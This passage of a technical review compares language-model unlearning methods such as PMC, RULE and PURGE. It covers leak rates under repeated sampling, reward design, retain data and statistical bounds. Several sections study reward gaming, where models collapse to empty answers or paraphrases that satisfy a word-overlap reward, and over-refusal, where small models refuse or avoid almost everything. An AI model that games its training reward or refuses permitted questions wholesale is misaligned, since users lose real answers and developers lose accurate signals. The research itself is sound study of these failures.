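A simplified reward shows why the original answer fades without any loss that pushes it down. Suppose safe answers earn 1, leaks earn 0, and the model leaks with probability L. The method chooses a leak only if all n samples leak, which happens with probability Lⁿ. If the model learned to reproduce the chosen answers exactly, one round would change its leak rate from L to Lⁿ. With n = 5, a rate of 0.85 would fall to 0.44 and then to 0.02. A rate of 0.99 would fall to 0.95, 0.78, 0.28 and 0.002, so the change would be slow at first and then sudden.

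Training makes no progress in two cases. If L is exactly 1, there is no safe answer to choose. If n is 1, there is nothing to choose between, so the leak rate stays the same on average. A model that trains on a small number of its own samples can still lose some answers by chance, but those may be the safe ones.

Scholten and colleagues prove a general version for any bounded reward r. If the original model at least occasionally gives answers with the maximum reward, the expected value of exp(r) converges to its maximum and its variance goes to zero. The proof assumes unlimited samples and a model that can fit any distribution.

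The reward is only a proxy for secrecy. If the original model's answer was "Her books focus on leadership", the reply "She teaches managers to guide their teams" would share no words with it, so it would earn the maximum reward of 1 while still revealing the subject of her books.

### How well does partial model collapse work?

Scholten and colleagues tested PMC on TOFU's forget10 split with Phi-1.5, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 12B. They tried 100 combinations of settings for each method and found that PMC gave a better balance between forgetting and utility than gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, DPO or training the model to reply "I don't know". For Gemma, they ran each combination only once and left out NPO and DPO.

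They then drew 100 answers per question from the Llama models, at temperature 0.9 and top-p 0.95, and recorded the highest ROUGE-L score. PMC leaked far less than the methods that suppress answers. The model trained on "I don't know" also resisted sampling, but it leaked heavily when they forced its answers to begin with "The answer is:". PMC resisted this forced opening too. It may have succeeded partly because the Llama models typically collapsed to ending the answer immediately, and an empty answer earns the maximum reward because it shares no words with the true one.

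Two other tests give clearer reasons to avoid lowering the probability of the true answer. Scholten and colleagues turned 84 TOFU questions into multiple-choice questions with reworded answers. After NPO, the correct option was often the one to which the model gave the lowest probability, so an attacker could find it by picking the least likely option. PMC left no such pattern. They also measured the probability the models gave to tokens from the forget set in unrelated Wikipedia text. NPO lowered it by 0.12 on average, while PMC produced no consistent shift.

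The next table shows accuracy on general tests before and after PMC. ARC has an easy and a harder set of school science questions.

| Model | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.446 → 0.428 | 0.762 → 0.689 | 0.417 → 0.406 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.437 → 0.434 | 0.738 → 0.723 | 0.604 → 0.592 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.608 → 0.603 | 0.835 → 0.842 | 0.715 → 0.693 |

Most changes are small, but Phi-1.5 lost seven points on ARC-Easy. The starting scores come from models not yet fine-tuned on the TOFU authors, so some of the loss may come from that fine-tuning.

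During PMC, utility drops in the epoch when the answers to forget questions collapse, then quickly recovers, so a developer who stopped at the wrong moment would get a damaged model. The timing depends on the number of samples. In one set of runs with 10 samples per question, Phi-1.5 did not reach the maximum reward until the eighth epoch. With fewer samples, it settled on answers with lower rewards.

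A pilot on a reduced version of MUSE-News also gave promising results, but Scholten and colleagues draw no conclusions from it because the benchmark's questions cover so few of the sentences.

### Partial model collapse against RULE

Reisizadeh and colleagues, who designed the competing method, made the only direct comparison with the loop. On TOFU, PMC had a leak@1 of 0.010 and a leak@128 of 0.149, leaking less than every method in their table except RULE-GradDiff. PMC's weakness was its retain score of 0.235, compared with 0.369 for the original model and 0.397 for RULE-GradDiff.

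The low retain score is hard to reconcile with the small losses that Scholten and colleagues report. The two groups used different models and measures, and PMC is sensitive to the number of samples, the retain weight and the stopping point. A run that ended during the temporary drop in utility could look much worse than one that continued.

Reisizadeh and colleagues attribute the gap partly to PMC updating only the forget set. PMC does train on retain examples, but unlike RULE, it doesn't add the model's own correct answers to them. This extra retain data could explain much of RULE's lead in the retain score, and a developer could easily add it to PMC too. The leakage test also favours RULE, because RULE trains against the same entailment score that the test uses, while PMC trains on word overlap. A fairer experiment would give both methods the same detector and retain data.

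### Rewarding answers that avoid forbidden terms

Reinforcement learning scores a model's answers, then raises the probability of those that score well and lowers the probability of those that score badly. Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026) apply it to unlearning in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, using a method called PURGE (Policy Unlearning through Relative Group Erasure).

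To make a model forget a famous person with PURGE, researchers first ask it questions about that person. GPT-4 extracts names and concepts from the answers, and the researchers check them and keep the 50 most descriptive. An answer scores 1 if it contains none of these terms and 0 otherwise.

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, then compares several answers to the same question. Each answer's weight in training, called its advantage, is

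(reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

If two of eight answers avoid the forbidden terms, those two each get an advantage of about 1.73 and the other six each get −0.58. Training then makes the first two more likely and the rest less likely. GRPO also limits the size of each update and adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

Zaradoukas and colleagues tested PURGE on Real World Knowledge Unlearning (RWKU), a benchmark about famous people whom models learned about in their original training. The table shows scores for Phi-3-Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. Lower is better in the first three columns and higher is better in the last.

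| Method | Fill in the blank | Direct questions | Adversarial prompts | Questions on related facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.483 | 0.523 | 0.601 | 0.538 |
| NPO | 0.296 | 0.257 | 0.369 | 0.457 |
| PURGE | 0.428 | 0.422 | 0.481 | 0.525 |

PURGE preserved related knowledge better than NPO but forgot much less. Its fluency score rose from 133.6 to 140.9. It used about 1/22 as much forget text as NPO, and Zaradoukas and colleagues suggest this is why it forgot less.

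They offer a mathematical limit on the harm to other abilities. For any measure of utility between 0 and 1,

change in average utility ≤ √(KL / 2)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's answers have moved from the original's. They report a KL of about 0.05, which gives a limit of 0.158. They describe this as a relative drop of at most about 16%, but it is an absolute change, so a score of 0.68 could fall to 0.52. The observed losses were much smaller, with the largest being a fall from 0.680 to 0.644 in general ability.

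The limit may also be looser than this figure, because it depends on the divergence over whole answers to retain questions, while the training objective estimates KL token by token on forget questions. If 0.05 is an average per token, a 50-token answer could have a divergence of about 2.5, and the limit would then exceed 1 and rule nothing out.

### Which methods need the true answer?

RULE needs the true answer because its detector compares every sample with it, while PMC needs only the question and the original model. This helps when the source documents are missing, but PMC still uses the private information. On TOFU, the original models' greedy answers had ROUGE-L scores between 0.92 and 0.99 against the true answers, so PMC's reward uses a near copy of the text the model should forget. PURGE replaces that text with a list of terms, but the list is still sensitive and can leave out facts.

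Reinforcement UnLEarning, an unrelated method from the paper *RULE*, trains the model to refuse questions about a person. It needs neither the true answers nor a list of facts. For a forget question, it gives half the reward for a recognisable refusal and half for naming the person, so that the refusal makes clear what the model won't discuss.

A fourth approach needs the forget texts themselves. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to predict which data owner's material an answer resembles. Its method, DareU, then rewards answers that the classifier does not trace to the owner who asked for deletion. The aim is to match the retrained model, which would normally give a plausible wrong answer. For one TOFU question, the reward favoured the retrained model's invented book title, which the classifier scored at 0.006, over a string of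 repeated words, which it scored at 0.28 (lower is better).

On TOFU with Llama 2 7B, DareU lowered ROUGE-L on forget questions from 0.908 to 0.407, close to the retrained model's 0.381. On retain questions it scored 0.797, below the retrained model's 0.917 but well above NPO's 0.318. Lu and colleagues do not report leak@k, so these results do not show how DareU compares with RULE under repeated sampling.

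### What if no sampled answer is safe?

If all eight answers in a PURGE group contain forbidden terms, they all get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from their scores. Larger groups help only a little when safe answers are rare. If 1% of answers are safe, a group of eight has no safe answers 92% of the time, and a group of 32 has none 72% of the time.

PMC can still choose among leaked answers because its reward is graded. It picks the one that shares the fewest words with the original answer and trains the model to repeat it. Over several rounds, this may move the model towards safe answers, or the model may settle on a paraphrase of the original.

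Pushing down leaked answers does not require a safe sample. On fresh samples, its average effect also vanishes as L approaches 1, but RULE reuses each batch for five epochs. The reuse keeps lowering the probability of the sampled leaks and raises the probability of other answers, which may be safe or may be leaks too.

Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, show how serious the problem can be. They used GRPO to make Qwen2.5 models forget ten famous people. For one reward, a judge model gave full marks to useful answers about a broader topic that revealed nothing about the person. Starting from the ordinary model, training made progress for five of the ten people at 0.5 billion parameters, two at 1.5 billion, one at 3 billion and none at 7 billion. In pilot runs of the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models with a PURGE-style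 reward, using groups of 16 and 32 answers instead of 8 did not solve the problem.

A short period of supervised training on suitable broad answers gave GRPO safe answers to reinforce, although this training alone left substantial leakage, with median rates between 55% and 98%. Reinforcement UnLEarning depends on a similar first stage, which trains the model to refuse. Llama 3 8B's score on RWKU forget questions fell from 76.9 to 27.7 with that stage, but only to 71.4 without it.

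### Can training end in one stock reply?

Rewarding the model only for avoiding leaks does not train it to answer well. Balbastre and colleagues compared four rewards after the supervised first stage, testing on questions they had kept out of training. The table gives the median share of answers with each property for the smallest and largest models. An answer can count as both useful and avoidant if it moves to a broader topic.

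| What the reward favours | Size | Useful on a broad topic | Leaks in meaning | Refuses or avoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forbidden terms | 0.5B | 0.058 | 0.025 | 0.983 |
| No forbidden terms | 7B | 0.958 | 0.500 | 0.183 |
| No forbidden terms and no refusal | 0.5B | 0.908 | 0.575 | 0.200 |
| No forbidden terms and no refusal | 7B | 0.975 | 0.367 | 0.458 |
| Useful broad answer, by a judge | 0.5B | 0.983 | 0.008 | 0.708 |
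| Useful broad answer, by a judge | 7B | 0.983 | 0.017 | 0.775 |
| Refusal | 0.5B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Refusal | 7B | 0.092 | 0.067 | 0.950 |

With PURGE's kind of reward, in the first two rows, the small model refused or avoided almost everything, while the large one gave fuller answers that revealed the facts in other words. Only the judge's reward combined useful answers with little leakage at every size. All four rewards lowered the RWKU forget score of the 3-billion-parameter model, so that score alone was not enough to tell which model had merely learned to refuse. Balbastre and colleagues used greedy decoding in their own test, so even the best model might leak under repeated sampling.

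Reinforcement UnLEarning trains the model to refuse questions about the people it should forget, so its main risk is refusing too much. To counter this, it also rewards normal answers to boundary questions, which replace the person to be forgotten with someone else, such as Stephen King with J. K. Rowling. With these questions in training, the score on related knowledge fell from 87.6 to 73.7. When the researchers replaced them with questions about other people to be forgotten, the score fell to 23.6.

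PMC has no such target reply. If all safe answers earned the same reward and the model could fit the chosen samples exactly, the safe answers would keep their relative proportions as the leaks disappeared. In practice, limited samples and a reward based on word overlap narrow the range of answers. Besides empty answers, Scholten and colleagues saw invented facts, gibberish and stock phrases such as "The answer is not available".

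A uniform refusal may be acceptable for hazardous knowledge, where the restriction is no secret. For personal data, Lu and colleagues object that a refusal reveals who asked to be forgotten. They propose giving a plausible wrong answer instead. This avoids revealing the request, but if the person is real, the model would be spreading false information about them.

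## What does repeated unlearning cost the rest of the model?

A model that can no longer write sensible answers cannot leak, so a leak rate means little without also measuring what else the model has lost. The only published measure of this for RULE is how well the model answers each benchmark's retain questions. RULE has no published scores on general exams such as MMLU, although partial model collapse does.

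### RULE's retain scores

Reisizadeh and colleagues sample 200 answers to each retain question and average the scores. They score answers by entailment on TOFU and by ROUGE-L on MUSE-News. Higher scores are better. RULE's forget loss is GradDiff on TOFU and NPO on MUSE-News.

| Model | TOFU | MUSE-News |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.369 | 0.32 |
| Retrained | 0.382 | Not given |
| GradDiff | 0.364 | 0.21 |
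| NPO | 0.369 | 0.30 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.350 | 0.24 |
| RULE | 0.397 | 0.20 |

On TOFU, RULE scores higher than both the original and the retrained model, most likely because the loop adds the model's own correct answers to the retain set. The score is an average over random samples, so it rises when a model more consistently gives an answer it already knew. The test questions also come from the retain set used in training. Running the loop without the added retain answers would show how much of the gain comes from them, but Reisizadeh and colleagues do not report such a run.

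*Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) found that an unlearned model can score higher than the original on TOFU's standard utility measure without giving correspondingly better answers. RULE's retain score is a different measure, but it too could rise while the model gets worse at things the benchmark does not test.

On MUSE-News, the loop started from the BLUR-NPO model and lowered its retain score from 0.24 to 0.20. This fall of about 17% is slightly larger than the 14% fall in leak@128, so some of the reduced leakage may come from the model becoming worse at answering news questions in general. However, leak@1 rose from 0.12 to 0.15, which counts against this explanation, since a weaker model should also leak less on a single attempt.

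The added retain answers probably help less on MUSE-News, where the model gets fewer retain questions right and so has fewer correct answers to add.

### Why later rounds can do more damage

Leaked answers consist mostly of words the model also uses in other answers. Gradient ascent that suppresses "Ji-Yeon Park's books primarily focus on leadership" also lowers the probability of "books", "primarily" and "focus", which appear in answers about authors the model should remember. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025) applies the forget loss only to selected tokens. On TOFU and MUSE-News, this preserved performance on retained data better than suppressing every token did, with comparable forgetting.

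Unlearning a topic can make a model fail an unrelated question that contains a single word from that topic. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, made a Llama model forget the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. They then asked which letter is the first to appear a second time in "Challenger". The original model correctly answered L. After GradDiff the model answered S, and after RMU it only repeated the word "Answer".

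Detectors also let harmless answers into the forget set, and training on these can damage the rest of the model more than training on real leaks. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, used gradient ascent to make a model forget five facts about each of 20 TOFU authors. In a second run, they added five facts per author that the model had never seen. After 60 steps, the average probability of the known facts was similar in both runs (0.31 and 0.29), but the probability of correct answers about retained authors fell from 0.995 to 0.66 in the first run and to 0.41 in the second. The model had no knowledge of the added facts to erase, so training on them mostly disturbed what it knew about other authors.

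Unlike these unknown facts, a harmless answer in the loop is one the model sometimes gives, so its probability is less extreme and suppressing it may do less damage.

Kim and colleagues also compared three ways of building a forget set from a language model's answers. The loss on retain data rose by 3.53 when 91% of the set fell outside the injected TOFU facts, by 0.31 when 68% did, and by 0.11 when 54% did. The 54% set came from their own method, which samples several answers to each question and drops facts that the model's answers tend to contradict. A loop could use a similar check on flagged answers, but the check would also drop rare leaks, which repeated sampling is supposed to find.

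The forget set also grows. In RULE-GradDiff's first round on TOFU, it would grow from 400 pairs to about 2,500 if the method keeps repeated answers. Each epoch would then have about six times as many updates if training draws one retain example for each forget example. The retain set would grow too, from 3,600 pairs to about 10,000 if 36% of the 18,000 sampled answers are correct, but the number of retain pairs per forget pair would still fall from nine to about four. With a fixed retain set, it would fall to 1.4.

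### Suppressing what the model has already forgotten

RULE keeps the original answers in every round's forget set, although the initial unlearning has already made many of them unlikely. Gradient ascent changes the logits of these unlikely answers the most. With learning rate η, it lowers the logit of an answer with probability 0.01 by 0.99η, compared with 0.01η for an answer with probability 0.99. NPO counteracts this by giving an answer less weight as it becomes less likely.

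Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the damage from repeated unlearning in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*. They made the small model Phi-1.5 forget five groups of four TOFU authors, one group after another. Their method, ALKN, adjusts the strength of unlearning based on how much the model still knows and tries to change different weights for each group. The table shows general utility after each group, starting from 0.524.

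| Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.477 | 0.443 | 0.349 | 0.225 | 0.081 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.482 | 0.447 | 0.381 | 0.309 | 0.184 |
| ALKN | 0.513 | 0.485 | 0.463 | 0.458 | 0.453 |

With NPO, unlearning the first group lowered utility by 0.04, and unlearning the fifth lowered it by 0.12. The model had already partly forgotten the authors in later groups before it unlearned them, so using the same strength was excessive. When Wuerkaixi and colleagues unlearned each group separately from the original model, to about the same degree of forgetting, utility fell less.

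*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar decline on MUSE-News. Over four successive unlearning requests, SimNPO's score on retained knowledge fell from 0.475 after the first to 0.298 after the last. Adding a loss term that separates forget and retain material inside the model limited the fall to 3%, from 0.423 to 0.410. But with this term, forgetting weakened with each request, from 0.839 to 0.604, while SimNPO's forgetting improved from 0.556 to 1.000.

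These experiments add new material at each stage, whereas RULE returns to the same facts in new wordings, and only three times. The damage may therefore grow more slowly in RULE, but the experiments show that a model can seem undamaged after one round and still fail after several.

### Reveal-and-Release

Few papers on repeated unlearning report how the model's other abilities change after every update. *Reveal and Release* (Xie, Teng and colleagues, 2025) does so for a method that also uses the model's own output. Unlike RULE, the method generates the forget data once, from the original model, and does not sample again as the model changes.

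To generate the data, the method searches for instructions that draw out as much of the behaviour to be forgotten as possible. It scores the resulting answers for relevance, such as how toxic they are, and for diversity, using an estimate of how many distinct answers the set contains. A small neural network guides the search by learning to predict which instructions will score well. After each search, the method adds the answers from the best instruction to the forget set, then searches for another whose answers differ from those already collected. For toxicity, one of the best instructions asked for "a response that is toxic and insulting".

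The unlearning itself works by adding and subtracting weights:

1. Fine-tune the model on the forget data, storing the changes in a small separate set of weights called a LoRA module.
2. Subtract a multiple of these changes from the model, which moves it away from the unwanted behaviour.
3. Fine-tune the new model on retain data and add a multiple of those changes.
4. Train a new forget module on the updated model and subtract it. Repeat steps 3 and 4 as needed.

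The developer chooses the multiples by testing the model. A subtraction should remove at least 90% of the remaining unwanted behaviour or, failing that, reduce it by more than it reduces utility. An addition should restore utility to at least 95% of its level at the start of the iteration.

The table shows the toxicity run on Llama 3 8B. Xie and colleagues sample 25 continuations of each prompt and average the highest toxicity score for each prompt across all prompts, so the measure has the same form as leak@25. The figures are for the harder prompts. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts Wikipedia text. Lower is better in both columns.

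| Update | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.731 | 7.21 |
| Subtract forget module | 0.342 | 7.81 |
| Add retain module | 0.469 | 6.87 |
| Subtract forget module | 0.305 | 7.55 |

The retain update more than reversed the damage to perplexity but brought back about a third of the toxicity that the first subtraction removed. The second subtraction removed it again and undid much of the improvement in perplexity. The final model is less toxic and predicts text slightly better than the model after the first subtraction, so the extra updates were worthwhile on these two measures. Perplexity on Wikipedia is a poor measure of whether the model can still follow instructions or recall particular facts.

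The same pattern is stronger in a second task, where the model should stop recognising people's names in text but still recognise organisations, concepts, locations and dates. The scores are F1, which combines how many names the model finds with how many of its answers are right. The last column averages the scores for the four retained types.

| Update | People | Retained types |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.537 | 0.464 |
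| Subtract | 0.247 | 0.280 |
| Add | 0.478 | 0.454 |
| Subtract | 0.179 | 0.311 |
| Add | 0.318 | 0.404 |
| Subtract | 0.031 | 0.203 |
| Add | 0.321 | 0.513 |
| Subtract | 0.143 | 0.493 |

The first retain update restored about 80% of the lost ability to recognise people, even though its training data covered only the other four types. Recognising different kinds of names probably depends on many of the same weights. The model forgot people's names most completely after the third subtraction, but by then its score on the retained types had also fallen by more than half. The final model recognises those types slightly better than the original did, and its score for people is about a quarter of the original's.

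The third task was to remove the ability to write code while preserving mathematics. Xie and colleagues used MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The share of MBPP problems solved fell from 0.693 to 0.003. The GSM8K score dropped from 0.744 to 0.596 after the first subtraction, recovered to 0.682 and ended at 0.651, a loss of about nine percentage points. The retain data were GSM8K training problems, so other abilities may have declined more. On a Mistral model, the GSM8K score rose from 0.376 to 0.441, probably because the retain updates made it better at these problems. RULE's gain on TOFU may have a similar cause.

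Xie and colleagues also tested whether the model's own answers make better forget data than text from elsewhere. For each source, they subtracted one module and adjusted the multiple to reach similar levels of forgetting. In the toxicity task, perplexity was lower with the model's own answers (7.81) than with an existing data set that used the same prompts (10.40). In the names task, the average score on retained types was higher with the model's own data (0.280) than with outside data (0.228). Toxicity was slightly higher with the model's own answers (0.342, compared with 0.325), so weaker forgetting may explain a little of the perplexity difference. The results still support the idea that training on text the model would not write causes unnecessary damage.

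### What belongs in the retain set?

The retain set helps most where unlearning does the most damage, which is usually close to the forget topic. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and built 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They unlearned each set separately and tested the model on all ten topics. The table shows the results for gradient ascent without a retain loss on Llama 3.1 8B. The perplexity column gives the factor by which perplexity rose, and the other columns give accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the passages.

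| Passages | Perplexity | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | × 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same topic | × 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other topics | × 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

Even on unrelated topics, accuracy fell almost a third as much as on the forget set. NPO changed perplexity far less, but its effects followed the same order. Before unlearning, Su and colleagues could also predict much of the damage from the texts alone, mainly from how similar the forget and test passages were. A developer could use such predictions to choose retain data, and update that choice as leaked answers change the forget set.

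*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found the same effect for individual retain examples. The examples closest to the forget set in the model's internal representations lost the most, so the paper proposes training on them more often. RULE instead draws five answers to every retain question, however close the question is to the forget set.

Closeness can also mean similar wording. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) gives the example that unlearning when the Italian historian Benedetto Varchi was born could damage the model's answer about when Donald Trump was born, because the two questions have the same form. For the TOFU question about Ji-Yeon Park, a useful retain example would therefore be a question about what another author's books focus on.

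Peleg and colleagues built a retain set that covers both closeness in subject and closeness in form or wording. For the Challenger disaster, it includes other facts about the shuttle, related events such as the Columbia disaster, and more distant topics. It also includes unrelated questions with the same form, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres, and questions that use the same words, such as how deep the ocean is at Challenger Deep.

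They compared this data with a simpler set of only direct questions about the disaster and retain questions on related topics. In the table, a fact counts as remembered if the model reveals it in response to any of several differently worded questions. Their own method, JensUn++, trains the model to refuse forget questions and to match the original model's probabilities on retain questions.

| Method | Remembered, simple data | Retain, simple data | Remembered, full data | Retain, full data |
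|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 51.1% | 100% | 51.1% |
| GradDiff | 16% | 23.8% | 4% | 45.2% |
| NPO | 96% | 40.8% | 12% | 39.8% |
| RMU | 100% | 46.9% | 100% | 49.8% |
| JensUn++ | 4% | 47.1% | 0% | 50.5% |

Better data nearly doubled GradDiff's retain score and also improved its forgetting. The full data changed the forget questions as well, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the retain set. With the simple data, NPO's score on general knowledge only fell from 86% to 85%, but its score on other facts about the shuttle fell from 44% to 16%, a loss that a general knowledge test alone would not have shown.

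Peleg and colleagues then used the full data to unlearn four topics in sequence. JensUn++ lowered the retain score from 53.2% to 51.6%, while NPO lowered it to 43.3%. So repeated unlearning doesn't have to destroy a model, but even with JensUn++, the model lost about five points on the facts closest to the forget topics.

A few close examples are not enough to preserve the model's other abilities. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting* (2026), retain performance stayed very low with only 10 or 20 of the most similar examples, and 40 gave the best balance. The type of data can also matter less than these results suggest. In *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), replacing general Wikipedia text with examples close to the forget topic raised GradDiff's score on neighbouring knowledge only from 0.564 to 0.584.

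### Gaps that standard tests miss

Even a carefully chosen retain set leaves most of a model's knowledge untested. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for harmless questions that a model could answer before unlearning but not afterwards. They took keywords from harmful texts in the forget set and wrote innocent questions about them. For example, a text about mixing explosives might lead to a question about mixing cooking ingredients.

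After NPO with a retain loss, 31.7% of the answers to such questions received the lowest possible score from a judge model, up from none before, usually because they were incomplete or gibberish. The MMLU score barely changed, going from 0.535 to 0.536. After RMU, 45.7% of answers received the lowest score, while MMLU fell by only about one point. For example, the RMU model could no longer coherently explain how virology relates to other sciences.

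Ko and colleagues also trained a second model to search for questions that made the unlearned model fail. Up to 98.7% of the questions it found received the lowest score. The search kept only questions that had already produced very bad answers, so this figure doesn't measure how often ordinary users would see failures.

They then tried a loop that repairs the retain set much as RULE extends the forget set. Each round searched for failures, put 600 of the questions into the retain set and ran unlearning again. The retain set stayed at 817 examples, so the new questions replaced most of the old ones. The table shows average scores out of 10 for LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with training on random answers.

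| Round | Questions from forget-set keywords | Newly found failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.45 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 6.15 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 2.45 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 4.66 | 1.09 |

The model got better at answering the keyword questions, then became worse than at the start, then partly recovered, although 100 of these questions were in the retain set throughout the repairs. Each search also found new questions that the model could not answer. Replacing so much of the retain set may have caused some of this instability, and a set that kept the earlier questions might have worked better.

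Repairing a model after unlearning can also bring back harmful answers. Ko and colleagues fine-tuned the LLMU model on the failures they had found, without further unlearning. Ordinary training raised the score on keyword questions from 3.45 to 7.49, but the share of harmful answers to forget questions rose from zero to 10%. When they instead trained the model to match the original's probabilities, that share rose to 90%. A developer who repairs a model after repeated unlearning would therefore need to sample it for leaks again.

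## When can the loop stop?

Reisizadeh and colleagues run RULE for three rounds regardless of the results. A developer who wants to use the results to decide when to stop needs a target leak rate and enough samples to show that the model has reached it.

### The retrained model also leaks

Zero leakage is probably too strict a target, because even the retrained model does not reach it on TOFU. That model never saw the answers, yet its leak@k is 0.169 at k = 1, 0.380 at k = 8 and 0.622 at k = 128. These "leaks" must be correct guesses or detector errors.

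Some answers are easy to guess. One question asks how the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa identifies in terms of gender, and the question itself suggests the expected answer, "part of the LGBTQ+ community". Other answers are much harder to guess. In 128 attempts at the question about Ji-Yeon Park's books, the retrained model's most revealing answer was "psychology". If every question leaked at the average rate of 0.169, leak@8 would be about 0.77, twice the measured value, so the leaks must be concentrated in certain questions.

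The retrained model leaks on 8.3% of questions under greedy decoding but in 16.8% of samples. This makes sense for guesses, since the correct answer is often one of several plausible ones but not the model's first choice. On MUSE-News, the retrained model also failed to give the new number of the bus to Hel, 669, under greedy decoding but produced it within 64 samples.

By this standard, BLUR-NPO and LoUK already leak too little without any loop. RULE-GradDiff's leak@128 of 0.041 is much further from the retrained model's score than plain NPO's 0.745 is.

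### Match the retrained model, or stop every leak?

Yoon and colleagues argue that unlearning should match the retrained model, so scoring below that model is not an improvement. For example, a model that gives blanket refusals can push its word-overlap score towards zero but behave quite unlike a model that never saw the data. If the deleted information also appears in documents the developer may keep, a correctly unlearned model should still be able to give it.

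*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) measures memorisation as the probability that a model trained with an example gets it right, minus the probability that a model trained without it does. Only this difference comes from the example. On TOFU, leak@1 is 0.288 for the original model and 0.169 for a model trained without the forget set, so the difference is 0.119. More than half of the original model's measured leakage would be there even if it had never seen the forget set.

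However, Triantafillou and colleagues call removing this difference "untraining". They reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept, for which the reference is a model trained without any examples of the concept, including those outside the forget set. The two references are the same on TOFU, where the forget set contains everything about the 20 authors, but differ greatly on WMDP, where the forget set is only a sample of documents from a large field.

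The opposing position is that the information should not appear at all. Someone whose home address a chatbot reveals has little reason to care whether the chatbot memorised the address or guessed it. Reisizadeh and colleagues design RULE to eliminate every leaked answer. Yoon and colleagues accept that this is often enough when a developer only wants to control what users see, but they would not call it unlearning.

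The choice hardly matters for a password or a document number, which a retrained model would almost never guess. It matters most for facts with few plausible answers, such as an author's genre. For these, a developer who wants to match the retrained model should compare the unlearned model with it question by question, because an average of 0.169 could hide a fact that nobody could guess but the unlearned model always reveals.

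Developers of large models will rarely have a retrained version to compare with. Yoon and colleagues suggest using the last version saved before the forget data entered training, or retraining on a smaller scale. If neither is possible, they recommend describing the goal as non-disclosure.

### How silence can reveal what is missing

A model can reveal what the developer removed by avoiding the true answer more than chance would explain. Suppose a model with no knowledge of Ji-Yeon Park would name ten subjects equally often, including leadership. After the loop suppresses leadership, an observer asks 50 times and gets only the other nine. If the model were guessing, the chance of leadership never coming up would be about 0.5% (0.9^50), so an observer who knows the ten candidates can infer that leadership is the true answer.

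A model's silence about a text more often reveals only that the text was in the forget set. *MUSE* tests for this with a membership inference attack, which tries to distinguish texts a model was trained on from texts it wasn't, using the probabilities of the least likely tokens in each text. Gradient ascent and one version of NPO made these probabilities so extreme for the forget texts that the attack could tell a forget text from an unseen one in more than 70% of random pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Variants that kept the model close to the original on retain data had the opposite problem and barely hid that the model had trained on the forget texts.

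The wording of a reply can have the same effect. In *FAME* (2025), a benchmark about fictional actors, an unlearned model answered questions from the forget set by saying it had no access to the information, while the retrained model gave ordinary wrong answers.

Reisizadeh and colleagues do not run a membership attack on RULE. RULE's leak rate is very low on questions that a retrained model often guesses correctly, which is a reason to try such an attack.

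### How many clean answers are enough?

If a question leaks with probability p each time someone asks it, n independent answers are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one leak therefore has the same form as leak@k:

1 − (1 − p)^n

This formula applies both to a developer looking for leaks and to a user who keeps asking. On TOFU, RULE samples 20 answers to each forget question per round, or 60 over three rounds. The table compares these counts with 128 attempts by a user.

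| Leak rate p | 20 samples | 60 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 64% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 72% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 12% |

The 60-sample column is too optimistic for RULE because it assumes the leak rate stays the same in all three rounds. The loop also ends with a training step, so it never samples the final model.

A clean result also gives an upper limit on p. The limit is the leak rate at which n clean answers in a row would occur only 5% of the time:

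(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The upper limit on the leak rate is about 14% after 20 clean answers, 5% after 60 and 1.5% after 200. These figures use the same Clopper-Pearson bound as Scholten and colleagues, at 95% confidence.

For at least 375 of the 400 TOFU questions, RULE-GradDiff leaked no detected answer in 200 samples. For any one of these questions, the samples alone can't rule out a leak rate of 1.5%. Even that rate is high if a user can ask many times, since it gives an 85% chance of at least one leak in 128 attempts.

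The average leak rate over many questions is easier to bound. If none of the 400 questions leaked in 200 answers each, the upper bound on their average leak rate would be 3/80,000, or about 0.004%. But an average that low could still include one question that leaks 1.5% of the time, if the other 399 never leak.

To show with 95% confidence that a question has at most a 5% chance of leaking within k attempts, a developer needs about 58 × k answers to it, none of which leak. For k = 128, this is about 7,500 answers per question, or three million for TOFU's forget set. At the speeds Reisizadeh and colleagues report for their evaluation, generating all three million would take about six hours and scoring them about 19 hours.

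Two further corrections apply:

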